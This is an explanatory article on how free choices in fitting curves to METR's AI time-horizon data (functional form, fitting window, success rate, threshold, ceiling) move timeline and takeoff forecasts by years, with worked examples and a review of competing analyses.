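# Free choices in fitting curves to AI trend data, and what they do to timeline and takeoff forecasts

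## How does a fitted curve become a forecast, and where do free choices enter?

Many forecasts about AI are trend extrapolations. An analyst collects past measurements of some quantity, such as the difficulty of the tasks AI systems can do, fits a curve to them, and extends the curve until it reaches a level that seems important. The date when it reaches that level is the forecast.

A timeline forecast gives the date when AI will reach a stated level, such as being able to do a month of a programmer's work. A takeoff forecast estimates how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the AI research. AI 2027, a widely discussed 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, contains both. For either kind of forecast, the analyst must make several choices that the data do not settle, and some of these choices change the result by years.

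### What the data look like

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran AI models on the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. To find it, METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* briefly describes the procedure.

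A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the system works unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date, and the trend that people use to argue about the next decade rests on roughly a dozen of these points. The 2025 paper covered 12 frontier models (the most capable of their day), from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of about 2 seconds, to its o3 in 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models and counted 11 as state of the art.

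Another common series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, so analysts can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Its points have no meaning outside the index, and a ten-point rise does not represent a doubling of any quantity.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input to progress rather than a measure of what the model can do. Kwa and colleagues estimate that it grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and the leading models of 2025. The estimates they cite for its doubling time range from 3.4 months, for 2012 to 2018, to between 6 and 10 months.

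### From a line to a date

On an ordinary vertical axis tall enough for o3's 110 minutes, GPT-2's two seconds and GPT-4's few minutes would nearly overlap at the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as long as the step from one hour to two. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so it forms a straight line on a log scale. The line's slope determines how long the quantity takes to double, and this doubling time stays constant only while the line stays straight.

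No straight line passes through a dozen noisy points, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. METR uses ordinary least squares. Write the line as

log₂(horizon) = a + b × date.

Least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models' points and the line. The doubling time is then 1/b. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

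The fitting rule slightly changes the result even here. Joining the first model directly to the last gives about 11.7 doublings, from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, in a little over six years, or one about every 190 days. The fitted doubling time is longer because o3 lies above the fitted line.

Getting from the line to a date takes one more step. Call the present horizon H₀ and the doubling time T. After a time t the horizon is H₀ × 2^(t/T). Set this equal to the threshold, the level that the forecaster treats as arrival, then divide both sides by H₀ and take logarithms to base 2. The result is

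time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level).

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Kwa and colleagues work an example with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Their threshold is a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is 257 times o1's horizon, or almost exactly 8 doublings. At 218 days per doubling (slightly slower than the paper's headline rate), the wait is about 1,745 days, or 4.8 years. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the trend would reach the threshold in September 2029.

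The forecast date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to o1's horizon or the threshold. Doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, the date would be about 0.6 years later, which is one doubling. The formula also takes the logarithm of the threshold, so raising it twelvefold, from a working month to a working year of 2,000 hours, adds only 3.6 doublings, or 2.1 years. In a later note published by METR, one of the paper's main authors accordingly wrote that the slope of the long-run trend and the extrapolated date are the numbers worth estimating, rather than the horizon of any particular model.

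### Two senses of "degrees of freedom"

In statistics, "degrees of freedom" usually means the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters. METR's line has two fitted parameters, a and b, and 12 data points, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom. A curve with 12 parameters could pass through all 12 points exactly, but it would be nearly useless for prediction. By this count, there is little wrong with METR's line.

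The other sense comes from psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. They simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise, in which a single test fixed in advance should be "significant" about 5% of the time. When they allowed four common choices (which of two outcome measures to use, and whether to add participants, control for gender or drop one experimental condition), the rate rose to 61%. Using similar choices in an experiment with real students, they obtained a significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people almost a year and a half younger.

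Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, or even to run more than one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, pointed out that a single test has the same problem if the researcher would have chosen a different test, just as reasonably, had the data come out differently. Something like this occurs in the METR paper, in plain view. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 lay well above the long-run trend, and they gave a second forecast from the 2024–2025 models alone, which moves the one-month horizon from about 2029 to about 2027. Had o3 landed below the line, a sensible analyst might have gone looking for a slowdown. (They say that they have low confidence in the shorter trend, because it rests on seven models.)

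The comparison with psychology is limited, because a forecaster is not looking for a significant result and no single answer counts as success. But if an analyst computes an uncertainty interval after making the choices, the interval leaves out the uncertainty those choices add. Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for the one-month horizon is only about two years wide. They say that it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that these account for most of their uncertainty.

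The freedom in the second sense can be large while the count in the first sense stays at two parameters. In METR's tables of January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) has a horizon of 320 minutes. The same tables give a doubling time of 196.5 days for a line that starts in 2019 and 88.6 days for one that starts in 2024. The formula then yields these waiting times, counted from the model's release:

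| Threshold | Line from 2019 | Line from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |

METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the entries would now differ somewhat. Each comes from a straight line with two parameters, and the longest wait is more than six times the shortest.

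### The choices, in the order an analyst meets them

The analyst starts by picking a measure, and even within METR's data must choose a success rate. Horizons at 80% reliability double every 204 days, about as fast as those at 50%, but they are four to six times shorter, so they reach any given threshold 1.1 to 1.4 years later. The kind of work affects the length of the horizon far more than the success rate does. METR reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

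Growth rates may differ too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR-based extrapolations with OpenAI's data on its own internal research tasks. He finds that the 80% horizon on those tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. The data cover a few months at one company, but the tasks are the sort of work that the forecasts are about.

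METR has been widening what it measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents evaluations aimed at AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new material includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. An analyst who plotted that skill would not yet have an upward curve to extend.

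The unit of measurement is also a choice. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The two gains look equal on a log-time chart, so fast growth between 2 and 30 minutes may partly reflect the choice of scale.

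The next choice is which data points to use and how to measure them. METR fits its trend to frontier models, does not test every notable release, and has to decide how to time the people and score the attempts behind each point. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite used for its January 2026 figures. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows that warning and leaves out every model above 16 hours. This is defensible, but it means the newest and strongest models do not affect the slope.

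The analyst then chooses the fitting window, which is the range of dates and the models within it that the fit uses. The coding-agents paper runs one fit from 2019 and another from 2023. The doubling times METR reports get shorter with each later start, at 196.5 days from 2019, 130.8 days from 2023 and 88.6 days from 2024.

The choice of functional form, meaning the type of equation, leaves the most freedom. The formula above holds only for an exponential. Under a superexponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and some such curves reach infinity on a definite date. Under a logistic curve, growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Kwa and colleagues fit an exponential, but they also argue that an AI able to do every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone ever builds such a system,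 they conclude, the long-run trend must have been faster than exponential.

The next choice is the threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose a month for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system that outperforms most experts given a month to work could write large applications and make scientific discoveries, and new employees start producing value for their employers after roughly a month. Kwa and colleagues note that their forecast covers month-long software tasks, not all month-long work. Other analysts forecast different events. For example, AI 2027 predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply than the researcher, and someone has to decide which horizon, if any, corresponds to it.

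Finally, many forecasters adjust the curve for effects that are absent from the past data, above all AI speeding up AI research. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would likely automate a substantial part of this research once horizons reached tens of hours. Suppose, in the o1 example, that the doubling time halves after five doublings, when the horizon is about 21 hours. The last three doublings then take 109 days each, and the one-month date comes 327 days earlier. The forecaster has to choose when the doubling time changes and by how much, because the fitted line determines neither.

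### Where takeoff forecasts differ

This adjustment can be a small final correction in a timeline forecast, but it is most of the calculation in a takeoff forecast. The forecaster has to say how much AI speeds up research, and how much that speedup in turn improves AI, under conditions that have barely begun.

In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which The Indian Express summarises in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with people still in control of the research.

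A forecaster who uses the 1.9 must still decide whether it will hold, grow or fade, and also risks counting it twice. If AI already accounts for part of the recent speed-up, a line fitted to recent models includes that part, so adding a separate bonus for AI-assisted research would count it again.

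## How can curves that fit the same data predict dates years apart?

METR's forecasts extend a straight line on a log scale. Other curves fit the recent points just as closely but reach the longer thresholds years earlier, or never reach them. The dates differ mostly because of curvature, which strongly affects long forecasts but is hard to estimate from a dozen noisy points.

### The main forms

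Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, so y rises by one whenever the horizon doubles, and let t be the date in years from some starting point. The other letters are parameters the analyst fits.

| Form | Equation | Doubling time | Infinite on a fixed date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth) | y = a + bt | Constant, at 1/b | No |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Shrinks if c is positive, because each year adds 2c to the number of doublings per year | No |
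| Power law | y = a + bt^k | Shrinks if k is above 1, lengthens if k is below 1 | No |
| Double exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Shrinks by the same percentage every year | No |
| Hyperbolic | y = a − m log₂(t* − t) | Each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before | Yes, at t* |

"Linear" here describes the logarithm of the horizon, not the horizon itself. Some analysts also fit logistic curves.

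Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. This measure follows the quadratic form, growing roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

Ord also gives a test for a finite-time singularity. Suppose a quantity A grows at a rate f(A) that depends only on its present size, and that this rate is always positive. The time it takes to climb from A₀ to infinity is

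∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If f(A) is A², the integral is finite and A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in finite time. If f(A) is A log A, the integral is infinite and A grows as a double exponential without reaching a singularity. Ord points out that recent models of AI improving itself usually set f(A) = kA^r. With that equation, any r above 1 produces a singularity, because the family contains nothing between an exponential and a hyperbola. Choosing this family therefore determines part of the answer before r is fitted.

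An analyst cannot dismiss the hyperbola just because it predicts an infinite time horizon. Ord compares the time horizon to a machine's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when the failure rate reaches zero. A system could reach that point on the kinds of tasks METR uses and still lack, say, creativity or the ability to keep learning.

### Why the curves agree on the data

Over a short enough stretch, any smooth curve is close to a straight line. By Taylor's theorem, if t is now measured from the middle of the data, each form in the table is approximately

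y = y₀ + bt + ct²,

plus smaller terms. Here y₀ is the level at the midpoint, b is the slope there and c is the curvature. The data fix the level and the slope fairly well, so every curve that fits will have similar values for both. The curves differ in c, and near the midpoint t² is tiny.

Suppose an analyst has 12 models, released at equal intervals over two years. The horizon is one hour at the midpoint and doubles every four months, which makes three doublings a year. Measuring y in doublings above one hour, compare

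- a straight line, y = 3t
- a curve, y = 3t + 0.5t² − 0.2

The −0.2 centres the curve on the same points as the line. Within the two years, the line and the curve are never more than about 0.3 of a doubling apart. At the last release, the horizon is 8 hours on the line and 9.8 hours on the curve.

METR's measurements are much rougher than that. In January, METR (2026) said the error bars on a model's horizon had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were wider for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. The errors are partly shared between models, so comparisons between models are somewhat more exact. If the 12 points scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the standard error of the estimated curvature is about 0.41. A curvature of 0.5 is then only 1.2 standard errors from zero, too few to reject a straight line. A curve that bends the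 other way by the same amount would fit about as well, but it would peak at 26 hours and never reach a working month.

A high R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, does not show which curve is right either. Even if the 12 points lay exactly on the curve, a straight line through them would have an R² of 0.99. Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential partly because its R² was at least 0.96. That is good evidence against badly wrong curves, and they report that a straight line in raw minutes and a hyperbola both fit poorly. The simplest hyperbola, with m = 1, halves the doubling time at every doubling, so the doubling time would shrink about 2,000-fold over METR's roughly 12 doublings. But a hyperbola with a larger m can bend as gently as the analyst chooses, and R² hardly distinguishes it from a straight line.

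Their other reason was that extra parameters would probably overfit 12 models, so the curve would follow noise in the data and predict worse. They considered a double exponential and noted that it includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, so it can always fit at least as well. The risk of overfitting is a sound reason to prefer the line when there is too little data to measure a bend, but it does not show that the bend is zero.

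### Why the forecasts part

For a straight-line fit to n points, the textbook variance of the error in forecasting a new point at date t_f is

σ² × [1 + 1/n + (t_f − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line, the tᵢ are the dates of the data, and t̄ is their average. The 1 accounts for the scatter of the new point, 1/n for the uncertainty in the line's level, and the last term for the uncertainty in its slope. Far from the data, the slope term dominates, so the standard error grows roughly in proportion to the distance from t̄.

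Three years after the last release in the example, the standard error is a little over one doubling. An interval of two standard errors therefore runs from about a quarter of the forecast to about four times the forecast. For a three-year forecast that looks respectable. However, the formula holds only if the true trend is a straight line, and the slightly curved alternative has by then gone far outside the interval:

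| Date | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Last release | 8 hours | 9.8 hours |
| One year later | 64 hours | 223 hours |
| Three years later | 2 working years | 456 working years |

If the analyst's value of c is wrong by δ, the forecast is wrong by about δ × (t_f − t̄)² doublings. Forecasting twice as far from the midpoint doubles the error from a wrong slope but quadruples the error from a wrong curvature. With a standard error of 0.41 on c, the uncertainty three years past the data is about 6.5 doublings, and an interval of two standard errors extends by a factor of roughly 8,000 in each direction. Estimating the curvature from 12 points therefore gives a forecast too vague to use. Analysts usually assume a value for the curvature instead, either zero or some other number, and most of the forecast's apparent precision then comes from that assumption.

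The two fits differ less in their dates than in their horizons because both climb fast. The line reaches a horizon of one working month about six and a half months after the curve does. It reaches 125 working years, a threshold some forecasters use, two and a quarter years after the curve.

The same arithmetic shows why a singularity date is hard to estimate. For a hyperbola, the curvature at the midpoint is c = b/(2R), where R is the time from the midpoint to t*. If b is three doublings a year and R is three years, c is 0.5, about the same bend as the curve in the example. Each doubling then takes about 10% less time than the one before, which is close to the rule in AI 2027's timelines model. If R is ten years, c falls to 0.15. An analyst cannot distinguish 0.5 from 0.15 or from zero using the 12 points, and so cannot tell whether the horizon becomes infinite two years after the last release,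 nine years after it, or never. Ord likewise concludes that, for self-improving AI in general, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the functional form.

The same problem arises with climate data. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) fits several curves to temperatures from 1970 to 2025, a far longer and better-measured series than METR's. The data are good enough to distinguish a constant rate of warming from a rising one, but they do not show which accelerating curve is right. Extended to 2050, a trend that grows as t log t gives 1.96 to 2.16 °C, a quadratic gives 2.18 to 2.38 °C, and a form with freely fitted curvature gives 2.50 to 3.48 °C.

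### Moss's test on METR's data

In February 2026, Jonas Moss made this comparison on METR's real data in his post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He used METR's January 2026 task suite and included models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

METR fits its line to horizons it has already estimated, whereas Moss estimated everything together, using item response theory. This is a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. The probability that a model completes a task is

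logistic[discrimination × (ability − difficulty)],

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a task's discrimination is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

Moss modeled a task's difficulty as rising linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people, plus a random amount for each task, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Each AI model's ability is the trend's value at its release date plus a random deviation. Moss ran the analysis with four trend shapes (linear, quadratic, power law and saturating S-curve) and kept the rest of the statistical model the same, so differences between the forecasts come from the shape.

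All four fit about equally well. Moss compared them with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model predicts each observation from all the others, and the four scores lay within about 6 points of one another. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, were all about 0.067. The curves were equally well calibrated on the past, and they gave these dates for the 50% horizon:

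| Trend | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

(The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold.)

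Switching from the linear to the quadratic trend moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by two years and seven months. The intervals overlap a good deal at one month, but at 125 years the quadratic's mean date is eighteen months before the linear interval begins. A reader who saw only the linear forecast would think a date in 2029 nearly impossible, although a curve that fits the data equally well puts the mean date in that year.

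Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. In a Bayesian analysis, the data update a prior, which is the range of values the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Here the data hardly moved the estimate of the singularity date from the prior. An analyst who forecasts with this curve gets back roughly the dates they put in, at least over the range that Moss's prior covered.

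The power law can describe either acceleration or slowing, and Moss's fit favoured an exponent above 1, which means acceleration. This is weak evidence that the trend is accelerating, because the plain linear trend scores almost as well.

Moss tested the curves by leaving out one observation at a time, which only checks predictions within the period covered by the data. The curves nearly coincide there, so similar scores were to be expected. He used priors chosen by AI coding tools and did not test how much the results depend on them, an important omission because his argument is about the influence of priors. He also treated the human completion times as exact, which he says makes his intervals too narrow.

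To date the 125-year threshold, all four of Moss's trends also assume that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of human time. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, while 125 working years is 250,000 hours, or 13 doublings more. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relationship should hold over that range. If METR could build much longer tasks, they write, it might again be unusually flat or steep. A flat stretch would make the 125-year date earlier and a steep one would make it later, even if the trend in ability were known exactly.

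### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss's post also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. The claim depends on what "80% success" means when tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Moss's "typical horizon" is the length at which the AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. His "marginal horizon" is the length at which the AI completes 80% of randomly picked tasks of that length. At 80%, the marginal horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it, but at 50% the two horizons are equal.

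Moss's linear model puts the typical 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 21.1 minutes and the marginal 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes.

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its success curve to all the tasks at each length, including hard ones, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that it was truly marginal either. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model, which also used the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, rather than ten times shorter. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks nobody had timed, for which METR relies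 on estimates. Moss's model counts errors in those estimates as variation in difficulty, whereas Barry handled the untimed tasks separately.

METR (2026) revisited the question in March and thought its 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase was hard to rule out. The factor of ten therefore looks like the weakest of Moss's findings, but such a large disagreement between two reasonable Bayesian models is a reason not to rely on any 80% figure.

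The disagreement affects forecasts less than its size suggests. The gap between 21.1 and 0.8 minutes is a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months at Moss's linear doubling time of 4.3 months. His linear dates move by the same amount, from February 2029 to October 2030 for a one-month horizon and from December 2032 to August 2034 for a 125-year horizon. With the quadratic trend, the delay is only 10 or 11 months.

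### Do the older data settle it?

Kwa also objected to the main claim because Moss had left out METR's older measurements, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa thought most of the alternative curves would fit the early years badly, and he guessed that the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit the whole period best.

Data covering a longer period gives better evidence about curvature. In the earlier example, spreading the same 12 models over four years instead of two would cut the standard error of the curvature to a quarter, because doubling t quadruples t². Six years of data can clearly show a gentle bend that would be undetectable in two.

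Moss then refitted all four trends to the combined data. The scores moved closer together, to within about 3 points, and the Brier scores were again nearly the same, at about 0.064. So the longer record did not show which trend fits best, as Kwa had expected it would. It did show a kink, with the models before Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) on a shallower path than the later ones, and a single smooth trend is hard to fit to both. Moss preferred to use only the newer data, arguing that the early points have doubtful value for a forecast.

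The longer window can measure curvature that well only if one smooth curve describes the whole period, and the kink is a reason to doubt that. Moss had considered fitting a line with a break but skipped it because the computation was slow. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later fitted one and reported the result in a comment on Moss's post. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. In the combination of the broken and unbroken lines that predicted best, the broken line had 64% of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win", since the two fitted almost equally well.

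The broken line bends once and then continues straight at the new pace, so its forecasts differ from those of any of the smooth curves. If the trend changed this way in 2024, a straight line fitted across the break is too shallow and gives dates that are too late. A quadratic fitted across the break extrapolates the single change of pace as an acceleration that never stops, so its dates for distant thresholds are too early.

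## Do the data rule out a plateau?

METR's data rule out a low ceiling on time horizons, but not a high one. A logistic curve looks like an exponential until it is close to levelling off, so an analyst can fit the data with almost any ceiling that is well above the latest measurements. Three researchers fitted such a curve in early 2026 and concluded that growth had already begun to slow, but new models soon passed the curve's ceiling.

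### Why the ceiling stays hidden

The logistic curve is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Here h is the time horizon, K is the ceiling, r sets the growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At t₀ the horizon is exactly half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the equation reduces to

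h(t) ≈ K e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt).

Well before its inflection, a logistic curve is approximately exponential. Its ceiling K and inflection date t₀ affect this early stretch only through the product K e^(−rt₀), where r is the growth rate. An analyst can therefore double the ceiling, move the inflection one doubling time later and get nearly the same early curve.

When the horizon is h, a logistic with ceiling K falls below the matching exponential by −log₂(1 − h/K) doublings. The gap is 0.15 of a doubling when the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, 0.4 at a quarter, and one full doubling at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. METR's error bars on a single model are typically about one doubling in each direction, so the gap doesn't exceed the error on one model until the curve passes its inflection point.

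A dozen models may not be enough to distinguish a plateau from a straight line. In the earlier example, 12 models are released over two years, with three doublings a year at first and a scatter of half a doubling. If the last model is at the inflection point, the best-fit curvature is −0.34, with a standard error of 0.41. If the inflection comes halfway through, with six models past it, the curvature is −0.67, which is 1.6 standard errors from zero and still not enough to reject a straight line.

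The choice of ceiling strongly affects the forecast. Suppose an exponential puts the latest horizon at 8 hours. Logistic curves with the same early growth and ceilings of 800 and 80 hours put it at 7.9 and 7.3 hours, a difference that METR could not detect. The exponential reaches a working month of 167 hours in about a year and a half. The curve with the 800-hour ceiling gets there six weeks later but never reaches a working year, and the curve with the 80-hour ceiling never reaches a working month.

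METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic. One is that small changes in data from the left side of the curve produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings, which is the problem just described. The other is that a logistic fits poorly because the growth shows no sign of slowing. This is less convincing, since a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits as well as the exponential does. (The saturating curve in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* scored about as well as the straight line.)

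### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its earlier data had its inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues' curve had its inflection on 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential.

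The inflection date gives a rough value for the ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports horizons on the original task suite of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. A curve that passes between them is at about 100 minutes in early June, the inflection date. A curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or a little under three and a half hours.

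The two error figures are not a like-for-like comparison, as Ge and colleagues say. METR chose its line to minimize squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimize squared errors in the horizon itself, then scored both curves on that measure. METR's line had the larger error on a measure it was not fitted to minimize.

A curve fitted in raw minutes, rather than on a log scale, is mostly a fit to the newest few models. A curve that is 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. A curve that is a hundred times too high for GPT-2, which has a two-second horizon, adds only 11. On a log scale, the error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about a seventh of a doubling, while the error for GPT-2 is more than six and a half doublings.

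This accounts for most of the gap between the two curves. An exponential refitted in raw minutes to nine of the 15 models, from GPT-4 onwards, has a mean squared error of roughly 100, much closer to the sigmoid's 27 than to 340. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, the ceiling, and includes the exponential as a limiting case, so it can never fit worse when both are fitted the same way. The sigmoid typically misses by 5 minutes and the refitted exponential by 10, but the horizons themselves are uncertain by far more than that. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 on the original suite, for example, runs from 68 to 281 minutes.

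The raw scale also hides how badly such a sigmoid fits the older models. A logistic that has a ceiling of 200 minutes, inflects in June 2025 and passes through o1's horizon of 39 minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, while METR measured 5.4 minutes.

The log scale suits these data better because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 both extend about a factor of two on either side of the estimate. An analyst may have good reasons to give the older models little weight, for example if the nature of AI progress changed in 2024. But it would be clearer to leave those models out and fit the rest on a log scale, so that readers can see the choice.

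### What the next models showed

When Ge and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026, one measurement was already above the 200-minute ceiling. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling.

The next results were much further above the sigmoid's ceiling. Using Kwa and colleagues' method, METR estimated a horizon of around 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, the estimate was at least 16 hours, the upper limit of METR's reliable range. METR measured both on its newer suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase for any model it re-measured, but raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same 55% brings it only to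 about five hours.

These results rule out a ceiling of three or five hours. They are compatible with a ceiling of 100 hours, because a curve with that ceiling would still be less than a fifth of a doubling below the exponential when it reached 12 hours. They also count against METR's long-run exponential. At one doubling every 196 days, a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025 would have grown to only about four hours by the following February, and the new models' horizons were well above that.

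Astral Codex Ten's reply, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also wrote the narrative of AI 2027. The other places go to two series of official forecasts, one that kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to level off and one that kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to steady. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but he objects that forecasters keep placing the end at the time they are writing.

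The body of the paper is more cautious than this criticism suggests. Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is plausible, that a plateau deserves equal consideration, and that data alone are not enough to choose between them. The last claim still holds after the new measurements. The title of the later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is a much stronger claim.

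### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also had a reason to expect slowing that does not depend on the single sigmoid. Since OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, developers have trained models to reason through a problem step by step before answering. On their account, the gains from larger models and more data were levelling off by then, and reasoning kept the overall trend going. Their second model is

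horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where base capability and reasoning capability each follow a logistic curve in the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The γs are fitted parameters. The fit puts the inflection for base capability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026.

The paper's error scores strongly favour this model, but they probably cannot be used to rank the models. The mean squared error is 203.69 with logistic curves for the two components and 2,874.67 with exponentials. METR's single exponential is a special case of the two-exponential model (with γ₂ set to zero), yet its error is only 339.93, about an eighth as large. A model should not do worse than its own special case by the criterion used to fit it. But Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component models to the pass and fail results on individual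 tasks, with priors on the parameters, and then scored them on squared errors in the horizon.

The inflection for reasoning is also more than six months later than the newest model in the data, so early data cannot determine its date. The premise behind it has better support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, but does not show whether the boost will last.

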